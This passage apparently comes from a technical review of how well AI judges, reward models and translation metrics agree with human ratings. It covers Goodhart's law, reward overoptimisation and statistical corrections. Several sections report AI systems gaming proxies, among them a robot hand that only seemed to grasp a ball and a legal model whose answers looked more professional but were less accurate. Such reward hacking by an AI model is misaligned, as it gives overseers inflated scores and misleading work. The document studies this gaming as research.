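The standard error for Fable 5 is √(0.60 × 0.40 / 92), or 5.1 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 50% to 70%. The interval for the human figure, based on 85 pairs, is about 68% to 86%. If the two errors are independent, the interval for the 17-point gap runs from 4 to 30 points. Narrowing the interval for one model to five points either way would take about 370 pairs. These calculations understate the uncertainty because the 92 pairs use only 50 proposals, some of them up to ten times. A model that misjudges a repeated proposal can get several pairs wrong.

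Fable 5 also had the highest score of 19 models, and if all 19 had guessed independently, the highest score would be about 60% on average. There is some evidence that its result wasn't just luck, because its score rose from 48% to 60% when it was allowed to reason for longer, and from 46% to 58% in a version where it scored one proposal at a time. But each increase was only about 11 of the 92 pairs. The other 18 models all scored within two standard errors of 50%. The lowest score was about 41%, and a score would have to be under about 40% to be clearly worse than guessing.

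The human figure of 77% isn't the ceiling. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that each researcher independently identifies it with probability a. Two researchers then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

Setting this to 0.77 gives an a of 0.87, so a perfect judge would match 87% of the labels. Similarly, a model that matches 60% of them picks the better proposal about 64% of the time. Errors in the labels pull every score towards 50%, so the gap between Fable 5 and a researcher would be 23 points instead of 17 without them. These estimates assume that one proposal is actually better than the other.

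Some of the models' mistakes were unrelated to taste. Reversing the order of two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, even though their instructions included the rubric that told researchers not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy on pairs written for the same question rose by 17 points, but there were only 18 such pairs, so the gain was about three pairs. The test also favoured people, who had an hour to discuss each group of five questions before settling on their scores, while the models had no discussion.

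### Unclear items can hide a judge's errors

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *Beyond correlation* that when many items are unclear, a poor automated judge can appear to agree with people as well as people agree with each other. People agree poorly on such items, so the judge looks no worse than they do. Researchers often use this comparison to defend automated judges.

In a hypothetical test with yes/no labels, all the raters agree on the clear items, but each rater effectively flips a coin on the unclear ones. The automated judge gives the raters' answer on 80% of the clear items and, like the raters, guesses on the unclear ones.

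| Share of clear items | Two people agree | Judge and a person agree | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | 53% | 2 points |
| 50% | 75% | 65% | 10 points |
| 90% | 95% | 77% | 18 points |

The judge is equally bad in every row, getting a fifth of the clear items wrong. In the first row almost nobody would notice.

An automated judge can appear to do better than human raters. If 70% of raters would answer yes to an item, two random raters agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while a judge that always gives the popular answer agrees with a random rater 70% of the time. Comparing the judge with a majority vote increases its advantage, because the majority usually answers yes too.

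Elangovan and colleagues recommend grouping items by how much the raters disagreed and reporting agreement separately for each group. Hwang and colleagues' results show why this is useful. Over all pairs, the judge's agreement with the experts was within four points of the experts' agreement with each other, but the judge failed to match more than a third of the verdicts the experts agreed on.

Comparisons between subject areas can mislead in a similar way. Developers build most translation metrics with data from WMT, so the metrics may work less well on other kinds of text. *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains* (Zouhar, Ding and colleagues, 2024) found that metrics trained on human ratings lost much more accuracy on biomedical texts than formulas based on the wording did.

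Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Watches the Watchmen?* that earlier studies of this question changed the translation systems, the annotators or the rating conditions along with the subject. Any of these changes could have caused a drop in agreement. Their study used the same six systems throughout, and the same annotators within each of three language pairs. The annotators marked errors in news, which was included in the metrics' development data, and in two technical fields, which were not. The dataset has 18,800 annotations.

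The metrics' segment-level agreement was as high as 0.69 in the new fields, but most of this apparent robustness disappeared once the researchers accounted for how well the annotators agreed with each other. On chemistry texts, the metrics reached 0.78 to 0.83, while human annotators reached 0.96.

A metric can have the same correlation with human ratings in two fields but perform worse in one of them. Suppose the correlation is 0.60 for both news and chemistry, but the ratings have a reliability of 0.49 for news and 0.81 for chemistry. By the attenuation formula, the metric's true correlation is 0.86 for news and 0.67 for chemistry. Schmidt and colleagues therefore recommend comparing a metric's agreement with human raters to the raters' agreement with each other in the same field.

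Even when people agree little with each other, a model may agree with them less. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) compares the errors that people and AI models marked in WMT's 2025 translations. Two rounds of human annotation overlapped moderately in which words they marked as wrong, with an F1 score of 0.45, while four AI models scored 0.30 or 0.31 against the human annotations. For text missing from the translation, the F1 score was 0.20 between the two human rounds and 0.15 for the best model.

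### Noise or a difference of opinion

Researchers usually treat disagreement between annotators as noise that averaging reduces. This suits errors that an annotator may overlook, such as a mistranslated chemical name. In Schmidt and colleagues' data, averaging annotations raised agreement between annotators by up to 0.11, so at least some of their disagreement was noise.

Raters may instead disagree because they have different preferences or beliefs. An average may then represent a compromise that none of them holds, and a majority vote discards the minority's view. If three of five people find a comment toxic, the usual label is "toxic", just as if all five had. A model that calls the comment toxic but expresses some doubt is closer to what people think than one that is certain, but both get full marks.

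The recorded discussions between the AI safety researchers contain both kinds of disagreement. Baig and colleagues used an AI model to sort the disagreements by cause. About 37% came from problems that more care or information could fix: one researcher had misread the proposal (17%), both found the text unclear (6%), it was unclear how far the proposal answered the question (5%), or one didn't know of relevant earlier work (9%). Another 21% came from different views about how much importance, novelty and practicality should count, which averaging would hide but not resolve.

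A further 23% came from different expectations, for example about how well a technique would work in new situations. These fit neither description well, because the researchers really hold different opinions but an experiment might show that one of them is right. Baig and colleagues mention other studies that measure research judgement by the results of experiments, so raters don't need to agree, but this only works for proposals that someone has carried out.

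Experts often regard a disagreement as legitimate. Hwang and colleagues revisited cases where an expert and the automated judge disagreed about whether a paragraph was relevant, and showed the expert the judge's reasons. Experts insisted on their own answer only 15% to 17% of the time. Near-experts were more likely than deep experts to adopt the judge's answer. Deep experts tended to call the difference subjective, so their greater knowledge did not lead them to a single correct answer, although seeing the judge's reasons may have influenced some of them.

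Researchers can partly separate noise from real differences in standards by asking the same people to rate the same items again some weeks later. If raters contradict their own earlier answers as often as they contradict each other, the disagreement is mostly noise. If each rater gives consistent answers both times, the raters probably have different standards. The distinction also matters for METR's adjusted merge rates, which treat the maintainers' rejections of human-written code as noise.

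When people have different standards, the gap between automated scores and human ratings depends on who does the rating. An automated judge might match one group closely and another hardly at all, as with the experts and crowdworkers who rated SummEval's summaries. Evaluators then have to decide whose opinion the benchmark should represent, and they leave that decision to chance if they collect votes from whoever happens to visit a website.

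### How many raters are enough

How many items and raters a benchmark needs depends on whether the aim is to find the majority opinion or to describe the range of opinions. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* reports an experiment by Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology. The researchers built a simulator that imitates how people rated items in five real datasets, which covered toxic comments, chatbot safety and offensiveness across cultures. They used it to generate results for two models, one of them deliberately worse, and checked how reliably they could detect the difference with different numbers of items and raters.

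The usual one to five raters per item were often too few for reproducible comparisons, and capturing the range of opinion generally took more than ten raters per item. About 1,000 ratings in total could be enough, but only if researchers balanced the number of items against the number of raters per item. Having many items with a few raters each worked best for measuring accuracy against the majority vote, while measures that compare the whole spread of answers worked better with fewer items and many raters.

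Total variation is one measure that takes disagreement among raters into account. For a yes/no question, it is the difference between the share of people who say yes and the probability the model gives to yes. Suppose a model gives a 95% probability that each of two comments is toxic. If everyone finds the first one toxic and 60% of people find the second one toxic, the model agrees with the majority on both, but its total variation is 0.05 for the first and 0.35 for the second.

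A few lines of arithmetic explain why the two aims need different designs. Let T be the total number of ratings and k the number of raters per item. If true quality varies between items with a variance of V, and raters' errors have a variance of W, then:

variance of the average score = (kV + W) / T

For a fixed total number of ratings, the standard error of the benchmark average grows with the number of raters per item, so an extra rating reduces the error more on a new item than on one already rated. If the variance between items and the variance between raters on the same item are both 400 (a standard deviation of 20 points), 1,000 ratings give a standard error of 0.9 points with one rater per item and 2.1 points with ten.

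Only the raters of an item can help estimate the share of people who hold a given opinion about it. If 60% of people would call a comment toxic, the standard error of the estimated share is 22 percentage points with five raters, 15 with ten and 11 with twenty. Even the majority label is unreliable when opinion is this closely divided. A majority of five raters would label the comment not toxic 32% of the time, and a majority of eleven would do so 25% of the time.

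Expert studies use far fewer than ten raters per item, mostly because of cost. Hwang and colleagues had two for each set of reports in their main test, and Baig and colleagues had four for each proposal. Hwang and colleagues paid an average of $31 an hour, so two rankings of each of the 200 sets cost roughly $10,000, and ten would have cost about $49,000. The figure of ten comes from data on toxicity, safety and offensiveness, where people's values differ a great deal, so it may not apply to checking citations.

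## What happens when a proxy score is optimised

Researchers usually check a proxy against human ratings on outputs that already exist. Developers may then use the proxy to select outputs or train a model. Either use changes the outputs, so the earlier agreement may no longer hold.

### Choosing the output with the highest score

Suppose a chatbot writes several answers to a question and a program shows the user the one with the highest proxy score. Researchers call this best-of-n selection. For each answer:

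proxy score = true quality + error

Assume that true quality (again, the average rating from a very large number of people) and error are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of zero. An answer with proxy score p then has an expected quality of:

expected quality = p × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

When a proxy score is the sum of true quality and independent error, the regression line for predicting quality from the proxy has a slope equal to their covariance divided by the proxy's variance. Independent error adds nothing to the covariance, so the slope is the share of the proxy's variance that comes from true quality. If quality and error both have mean 0 and variance 1, an answer chosen for scoring 3 has a predicted quality of only 1.5 and a predicted error of 1.5.

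With more answers to choose from, the winner's score contains more luck. These are averages for variances of 1:

| Number of answers | Winner's proxy score | Winner's true quality | Quality of the truly best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The gap between proxy score and quality grows from zero to 2.29, but users get better answers with each row of the table. A growing gap therefore does not by itself show that optimisation has done harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a level error, which is the same for every answer, does no harm.

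In the table, the winner always has 71% of the quality that a perfect choice would give. Under these assumptions, that share always equals the correlation between proxy and quality. The relevant correlation is among answers to the same prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested GPT-5 as a judge on 5,000 prompts with four answers each. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores supplied with the data, but picking the answer it scored highest captured only 21% of the possible improvement over a random choice.

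Much of the 0.47 correlation came from prompts whose answers were all good or all bad. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.27, which by the rule above would give about 27% of the possible improvement. The judge also gave equal scores to two thirds of the pairs. On a separate set of choices between two answers, asking the judge to compare them directly raised the share of the possible improvement captured from 21% to 61%.

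### When the errors have heavy tails

Selecting outputs by a proxy score can stop improving quality if a few of the score's errors are enormous. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this happens when errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavy tail, and quality has a lighter one. As the required score rises, the expected quality of the outputs that reach it returns to the average for unselected outputs. If the errors' tail instead falls off faster than any exponential, and quality has no upper limit, expected quality keeps rising.

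A rare glitch has a similar effect over a limited range of scores. In the earlier example, suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a phrase that wrongly adds 10 points to its score. Among answers scoring above 3, about 6% contain the phrase and the average quality is 1.66. Among those scoring above 6, 99% contain it and the average quality is 0.04, about the same as for a random answer. A check of 300 random answers would probably miss the problem, because there is a 74% chance that none would contain the phrase.

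If a proxy's errors are independent of quality, selecting for high scores can become useless, but it can't make the selected outputs worse than average. They can be worse than average only if large errors occur mainly on poor outputs. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives an example in which expected quality falls towards its minimum as the required score rises. With normal distributions, a link between error and quality changes the slope of the regression line but leaves it straight, so a proxy that is positively correlated with quality at first can't become harmful as the required score rises.

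Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two reward models, which predict human preferences. Most of the scores they sampled looked approximately normal, which suggests that the errors are light-tailed too. Their more hopeful result also requires the errors to be independent of quality, and they think this is probably not the case.

### Goodhart's law and its variants

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ..." The better-known version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", which Majka and El-Mhamdi trace to Keith Hoskin in 1996 and to Marilyn Strathern, who popularised it in 1997. This version is too strong if taken literally, because a measure with normally distributed errors remains useful after it becomes a target.

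Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimisation can break the link between a proxy and a goal:

- **Regressional:** selecting for the proxy also selects for its error, as in the table above.
- **Extremal:** selection leads to extreme cases where the old relationship doesn't hold, either because people learned it from too narrow a range or because it really is different there.
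- **Causal:** the person optimising the proxy intervenes in a way that breaks the relationship. A teacher who changes students' grades, for example, raises the measure without teaching them anything.
- **Adversarial:** someone with different goals exploits the proxy. In a story from colonial India that may not be true, officials paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras.

Answer length could be involved in the first three of these. A judge that gives random extra credit for length would make a regressional error. If longer answers were better throughout the judge's training data, it might keep rewarding length in answers far longer than any in that data, which would be an extremal error. If informative answers merely tend to be long, padding an answer would raise its score without making it more informative, which would be a causal error.

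*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the regressional variant as the easiest to deal with, because Bayesian reasoning can correct for it. Someone who knows the two variances can mark the score of 3 down to 1.5. Extremal failures are harder to foresee because ordinary outputs may show no sign of them, so collecting more human ratings of those outputs wouldn't help much.

Training can exploit a proxy without anyone intending it. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. Apologies became more and more common during training, until training collapsed. By contrast, the researchers who cut AlpacaEval answers down to a few characters knew how the length correction worked and deliberately exploited it. Shy's developers openly trained on metrics, and the results don't show which mechanism inflated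 its scores. A proxy can also come to agree less with human ratings when nobody is optimising it, as probably happened to GenEval when image models changed.

Majka and El-Mhamdi classify cases by outcome instead of cause. They call an outcome strong if expected quality falls to its minimum, weak if it stays below some level short of the maximum, and benign if it reaches the maximum even though the proxy's correlation with quality disappears among the highest scores. Normal errors are benign in this sense. With equal variances, the correlation is 0.71 over all answers but only about 0.30 among the 1% with the highest scores. Poor agreement on the best outputs therefore doesn't show that optimising the proxy was a mistake. (The terms vary: *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses "strong" for a negative correlation among the top scores.)

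### Summaries rated by people

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, optimised a proxy to different degrees and had people rate the results. The task was to summarise posts from the website Reddit. People compared pairs of summaries, and a reward model learned to predict which one they would prefer. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded outputs more likely, to train a language model on this reward:

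reward = reward model's score − β × log(P_new / P_old)

P_new is the probability the model being trained gives the summary, and P_old is the probability the original model gives it. The second term penalises summaries that the original model would be unlikely to write. A small β makes that penalty weak, so training can push the reward model's score higher. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of models with different values of β and asked people to compare the models' summaries with ones written by Reddit users.

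With light optimisation, people liked the summaries better than before. As optimisation grew stronger, their preference fell increasingly short of the reward model's predictions. Eventually the two were negatively correlated, so higher predicted preference went with lower actual preference. Independent errors could not have produced this. The experiment used an early version of the reward model, and a better one might have stayed accurate under stronger optimisation.

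Moderate optimisation was still very useful. People preferred the summaries of the finished 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human summaries.

Stiennon and colleagues also tested ROUGE, the overlap formula for summaries. When they used best-of-n selection to raise ROUGE scores, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with the reward models. ROUGE also became less accurate even when it wasn't being optimised. It agreed with people on about 57% of pairs of summaries from the imitation models, but on only about 50% of pairs from a model trained on human feedback, which is chance level. The reward models still agreed with people on 62% of the pairs from that model, so ROUGE's drop may not be fully explained by the summaries being harder to tell apart.

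### A larger model in place of human raters

Measuring the whole curve would take a great many human ratings, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then optimised answers against the smaller models and used the gold model's scores as the truth.

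They measured the amount of optimisation by how far the new distribution of answers had moved from the original one. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, where the sum runs over all possible answers:

KL = Σ P_new × log(P_new / P_old)

d = √KL

KL is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-n selection it depends only on the number of answers:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With natural logarithms, choosing the better of two answers gives a KL of 0.19, the best of 1,000 gives 5.9 and the best of 60,000 gives 10.0. The fitted curves for the gold score, measured from a starting value of zero, were:

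best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes how quickly the true score first improves, and β describes how strongly optimisation later reduces it (this β is not the penalty in the reward formula above). The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the other curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). If α is 1 and β is 0.25, best-of-n selection would reach its highest true score, 1.00, with about 150 answers. The true score would fall to 0.95 with 1,000 answers and 0.66 with 60,000, while the proxy score kept rising.

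Gao and colleagues chose the formulas by trying several, so a good fit to the original data is weak evidence for them. There is stronger evidence for the best-of-n formula, which they chose using data for up to 1,000 answers and which also predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right for very small d, where its slope becomes infinite.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, and more training data generally helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were hardly better than chance. Using a larger model to write the answers made little difference to the amount of overoptimisation, since the true score peaked at almost the same KL for models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters.

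Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the true score, and therefore most of β, to extremal failure, in which the optimised answers no longer resemble the answers the reward model was trained on. They link part of α to regressional error, which reduces the gain but can't by itself make the true score fall if the errors are normally distributed.

Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL than best-of-n selection to get the same improvement, so the same KL doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation for both methods. Adding a KL penalty to the reward, as Stiennon and colleagues had done, didn't raise the true score at a given KL. It had much the same effect as stopping the training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend on their settings.

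Kwa and colleagues show that a KL penalty can fail completely if the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed. A model could then get a very high average reward by occasionally producing an output with an enormous score, while otherwise hardly changing. They found no sign of this in the reward model they attacked. Making its highest-scoring text appear in 1% of outputs would have raised the average reward by only 0.03, with a KL divergence of more than 13.

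### What a simulated standard leaves out

The gold model's scores don't fully match human preferences. If the gold model shares a bias with the smaller models, as automated judges can share biases with voters, it will score the effects of that bias as improvements. Human ratings might then start to fall much earlier than the gold model's scores. Shared biases are plausible because all the reward models in the experiment had the same kind of architecture, and the smaller ones were trained on the gold model's labels.

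The gold model also gave perfectly consistent labels, whereas people disagree with each other and sometimes with themselves. People's labels can also differ from what they want. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to appear to grasp a ball. The simulation is good evidence that optimising a learned proxy can make the gold score rise and then fall, and that the curve can be predictable, but it does not establish the size of β for human ratings.

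The same difficulty affects much of the later research. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that learn directly from preference data, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula also fitted these methods, with about half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. However, the study measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the answers.

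### Tests from 2025 and 2026

One proposed remedy is to collect new preferences during training and update the reward model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested this with a 7-billion-parameter model in place of human labellers. It found that retraining slows overoptimisation but that each round brings a smaller gain, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

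Newer reward models often write out their reasoning before giving a score. According to the same survey, the reasoning versions did better on validation tests, but this advantage shrank and often reversed when researchers used them to train other models. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) gives an example with 4-billion-parameter models. Between training steps 320 and 460, the trained model's rating from its own reasoning judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its rating from a separate gold judge fell from 803 to 502. At step 460, a model trained with an untrained version of the reasoning judge had a higher gold rating, at 542. The paper cautions that this divergence doesn't establish that quality declined for people.

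A decline is easier to establish on tasks that have correct answers. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal questions with a proxy reward and checked its answers against known labels. Accuracy on 320 held-out questions fell by 43 percentage points, but the answers looked more professional because they were 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon.

That decline began early. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on a smaller set of 84 questions fell from 50% to 33%. The KL divergence from the original model was still below 0.01 at that point, far less than choosing the better of two answers produces, so staying close to the original model does not guarantee safety. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites an analysis by Khalaf et al. (2025), in which selection by a proxy could lead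 to improvement followed by decline, steady improvement, immediate decline, or decline followed by improvement.

Human ratings can help to predict the early part of the curve. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, use this approximation, written here with d as the square root of KL:

gain in human rating = A × d + B × d²

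This expression has the same form as Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve, with B in place of −β. A is the product of √2, the correlation between proxy scores and human ratings, and the standard deviation of the human ratings. B depends mainly on whether humans rate outputs with unusually high or low proxy scores higher than a straight line would predict. If A is positive and B is negative, the gains start to level off. Two proxies with the same correlation can therefore lead to different results if their values of B differ.

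Choi and colleagues estimated A and B from 30% of the items in existing sets of human-rated texts, then predicted the effect of giving more weight to high-scoring items in the other 70%. Including B reduced the prediction error by 34% for summaries, 26% for translations and 22% for summaries scored by a GPT-4o judge. For stories the reduction was only 6% and could be due to chance. The method covers only very gentle optimisation, up to a KL of 0.10, so even best-of-two selection is usually outside its range. Choi and colleagues also trained a real model, which achieved only about half of the gain expected from ideal reweighting. That test was scored by another reward model instead of people.

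Human raters have also confirmed some gains from optimisation. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), people compared answers from a model before and after reinforcement learning, without knowing which was which. By majority vote, they preferred the trained model in 50.7% of cases and the original in 8.7%, and the rest were ties. Four automated judges picked the trained model somewhat more often, in 57% to 62% of cases. The comparison was small and the raters weren't experts.

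This test compared only two points, before and after training. Stiennon and colleagues had people rate outputs at increasing levels of optimisation in 2020, but none of these newer studies did. It is therefore uncertain how far developers can now optimise a proxy before people notice a decline.

### A learned metric that matched the real reward

Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMetrics*, provide evidence that optimising a learned proxy can work about as well as optimising the real goal. Their method, released in December 2025, builds a metric for a new task from a small number of human ratings:

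1. A language model proposes criteria for judging the outputs, such as whether a travel plan includes local experiences, and turns them into automated judges.
2. A search adds suitable metrics from a collection of 48 existing ones and narrows the candidates to 30.
3. A regression finds the combination of candidates that best predicts the human ratings, and keeps the five most useful.

Agreement with human ratings stopped improving at about 80 rated examples. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, Kendall's τ was between 0.15 and 0.38 on five tasks, which was better than every alternative tested but still modest.

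Ryan and colleagues tested optimisation on an AI agent that handles airline customers' requests. A program can check whether the agent has completed each task correctly, which gives a verifiable reward. The researchers split 50 tasks into 25 for training and 25 for testing, ran the agent eight times on each training task, and built metrics from the 200 results. The labels came from the verifiable reward instead of human ratings, so the test doesn't show that metrics learned from 80 human ratings are safe to optimise.

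The method produced three metrics, covering compliance with airline policy, benefits for members, and when to pass a customer to a human. An optimiser then repeatedly rewrote the agent's instructions to raise its score on these metrics. After 2,000 runs, the agent completed 72% of the test tasks (±6 points over five trials). It completed 68% (±11) when the optimiser used the verifiable reward instead, and 60% with no optimisation. The difference between 72% and 68% is one task in 25, which is too small to show that either optimised agent is better.

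Conditions were favourable because the metrics were learned from the same kind of tasks that the agent later faced, and their criteria were close to what the real reward checks. The optimiser also changed only the agent's instructions, which probably gave it less scope to find strange outputs than long training would. Changing instructions alone can still exploit a proxy, however. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* reports a case from Wahi (2026) in which a prompt change raised a score from 23.1% to 80.0%. The score measured how well a model's reasons matched the expected ones, but the model was imitating the expected wording and was no more precise at identifying defects.

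Ryan and colleagues warn that metrics built from many examples of a few situations may pick up quirks of the data instead of quality. In the airline test, their filter removed two of the five recommended metrics for having negative weights, and they advise having experts look for others that the filter misses. They also found that metrics built with one language model worked less well when another model ran them. They say anyone who optimises such metrics should monitor the feedback the metrics give and whether the system is really improving.

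## Correcting automated scores with a small human sample

Developers who optimise a proxy need fresh human ratings to see whether quality is really rising, and they can use the same ratings to correct the proxy score. If people rate a random sample of the outputs, the average gap between their scores and the automated ones estimates the level error, which evaluators can add back to the proxy score.

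Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, turned this idea into a general method, which gives a valid confidence interval however bad the automated scores are. For an average score it has three steps:

1. An automated judge scores a large number of outputs.
2. People rate a much smaller random sample from the same source, and the judge scores that sample too.
3. The evaluator adds the average difference on the sample (human minus judge) to the judge's average on the large set.

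Survey statisticians have long used this formula, which they call the difference estimator.

### A worked example

Suppose a judge scores 5,000 chatbot answers from 0 to 1, with an average of 0.75. On another 200 answers, chosen at random, the judge's average is 0.74 and the human average is 0.90. Then:

corrected score = 0.75 + (0.90 − 0.74) = 0.91

The human ratings alone gave 0.90, and the judge's scores added only 0.01. The judge scored the 200 answers slightly lower on average than the 5,000, so people would probably have rated the larger set slightly higher. The judge's overall tendency to score too high or too low does not affect the result. If it had scored every answer 0.30 lower, the corrected score would still be 0.91.

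With n rated and N unrated outputs, the 95% confidence interval is:

corrected score ± 1.96 × √(D/n + J/N)

D is the variance of the differences between human and judge scores, and J is the variance of the judge's scores. Suppose both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 0.20 and a correlation of 0.7. Then J is 0.04, and D is 0.04 + 0.04 − 2 × 0.7 × 0.04, or 0.024. The interval runs from 0.89 to 0.93. The 200 human ratings alone would give a wider interval, from 0.87 to 0.93. The judge's 5,000 scores alone would give a much narrower interval, from 0.744 to 0.756, but it would be far too low.

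### How many ratings the correction saves

A later version of the method gives the judge's contribution a weight, w:

estimate = human average on the sample + w × (judge's average on the unrated outputs − judge's average on the sample)

A weight of 1 gives the simple correction, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. If there are so many unrated outputs that the judge's average on them is practically exact, the variance of the estimate is:

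variance = (H − 2wC + w²J) / n

Here H is the variance of the human scores and C is the covariance between human and judge scores. The variance is smallest when w is C/J, which makes it (H − C²/J)/n. The squared correlation, ρ², is C²/(HJ), so:

variance = H × (1 − ρ²) / n

Human ratings alone have a variance of H/n, so the correction needs 1 − ρ² times as many ratings for the same precision. A correlation of 0.5 saves 25% of the ratings, 0.7 saves 49% and 0.9 saves 81%. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, recommend the 1 − ρ² factor as a rule of thumb for planning studies. Without the weight, the correction would save no ratings when the correlation is 0.5 and the standard deviations are equal.

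When unrated outputs are limited, the saving is ρ² × N/(n + N). In the example, the best weight is 0.67 and the estimate becomes 0.907, give or take 0.020. Without the judge, people would have to rate about 378 answers to get the same precision.

Segment-level correlation therefore determines how many human ratings a metric can save. A metric with a correlation of 0.45 on single outputs would save only 20% of the ratings, even if it ranks systems almost perfectly. Tiwari's two small judges would save about 8% and 12%, and their generous scoring would not distort the corrected scores.

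For yes/no decisions, Chen and colleagues calculate the correlation from the judge's error rates. Suppose 80% of code changes are acceptable, and a judge approves 90% of the good ones and rejects 70% of the bad ones. The judge is right 86% of the time, but the squared correlation (ρ²) is only 0.34, so using it would reduce the number of human ratings needed by about a third.

The limit is stricter for the newest models. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction of this kind can save more than half of the human labels. Evaluators of the strongest available model usually have no better model to use as the judge. In the paper's experiments, the savings were even smaller.

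### Savings on summaries and answers

Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) reported the first results for generated text in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, using essentially the same weighted correction. They combined about 10,000 human judgements of news summaries and of answers to questions with scores from overlap formulas such as ROUGE and from a metric that compares numerical representations of sentences. The correction cut the cost of human evaluation by only 7% to 13%.

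One reason was that the metrics were weak. People judged 1,100 of 1,455 different answers correct, but ROUGE scored 815 of those correct answers below 0.5, often because their wording differed from the reference answer. For one system, ROUGE's correlation with human judgement was 0.31, which would reduce the number of human ratings needed by at most 10%.

The other reason was noise in the ratings. Let ρ now be the metric's correlation with the average opinion of an unlimited number of raters, and let γ be the variance of the raters' errors divided by the variance of true quality. Then:

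share of ratings saved = ρ² / (1 + γ)

For the overall quality of summaries, γ was 1.0, so even a perfect metric would have reduced the number of human ratings needed by only half. The metric would measure exactly how much better one summary is than another, but people would still have to rate summaries to set the overall level of the scores, and their ratings are noisy.

Chaganty and colleagues also asked people to correct each summary and measured how much they changed it. This reduced γ to 0.36, which raises the limit to 74%. But an edited summary cost about $0.40, compared with $0.15 for a rating. Editing also measures something slightly different from rating, since a dull summary may need no edits.

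### Which translation metrics save the most

Translation metrics have improved a great deal since 2018. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, published in August 2026, Gao and colleagues calculated how much human annotation these metrics would save in a comparison of two systems. The relevant correlation is between score differences, so for each pair of systems they calculated the difference in human scores and the difference in metric scores on every sentence. They squared the correlation between these differences and averaged the result over all pairs.

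This is a demanding test, because a metric gets no credit for giving low scores to translations of hard sentences.

| WMT dataset | Metrics compared | Best metric | Ratings saved | Saved by BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, 2022 | 31 | MetricX | 15.5% | 1.3% |
| English to Russian, 2022 | 30 | MetricX | 13.5% | 1.4% |
| Chinese to English, 2022 | 31 | COMET-22 | 9.3% | 0.5% |
| English to Chinese, 2023 | 34 | CometKiwi | 18.6% | 0.3% |
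| Japanese to English, 2023 | 35 | CometKiwi-XXL | 10.1% | 1.6% |
| Czech to Ukrainian, 2024 | 25 | MetricX-24 | 12.4% | 4.3% |

The best metrics reduce the number of human ratings needed by far more than BLEU does, but people would still have to provide more than four fifths of them. The data end in 2024, so stronger automated judges released since then might reduce the number further.

To check these predictions, Gao and colleagues simulated comparisons and counted how many ratings each metric saved. Across metrics, predicted and actual savings had a correlation of 0.86 to 0.99, depending on the dataset. The correction also fixed GEMBA's overly narrow confidence intervals. The corrected intervals contained the true difference close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than intervals from human ratings alone.

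A metric that ranks systems well doesn't necessarily save many human ratings. For Japanese to English, XLsim had the highest system-level correlation of the 35 metrics, at 0.987, so it would be a good choice for ranking those 17 systems without any human ratings. But using it in a human evaluation would save only 5.6% of the ratings, which puts it nineteenth.

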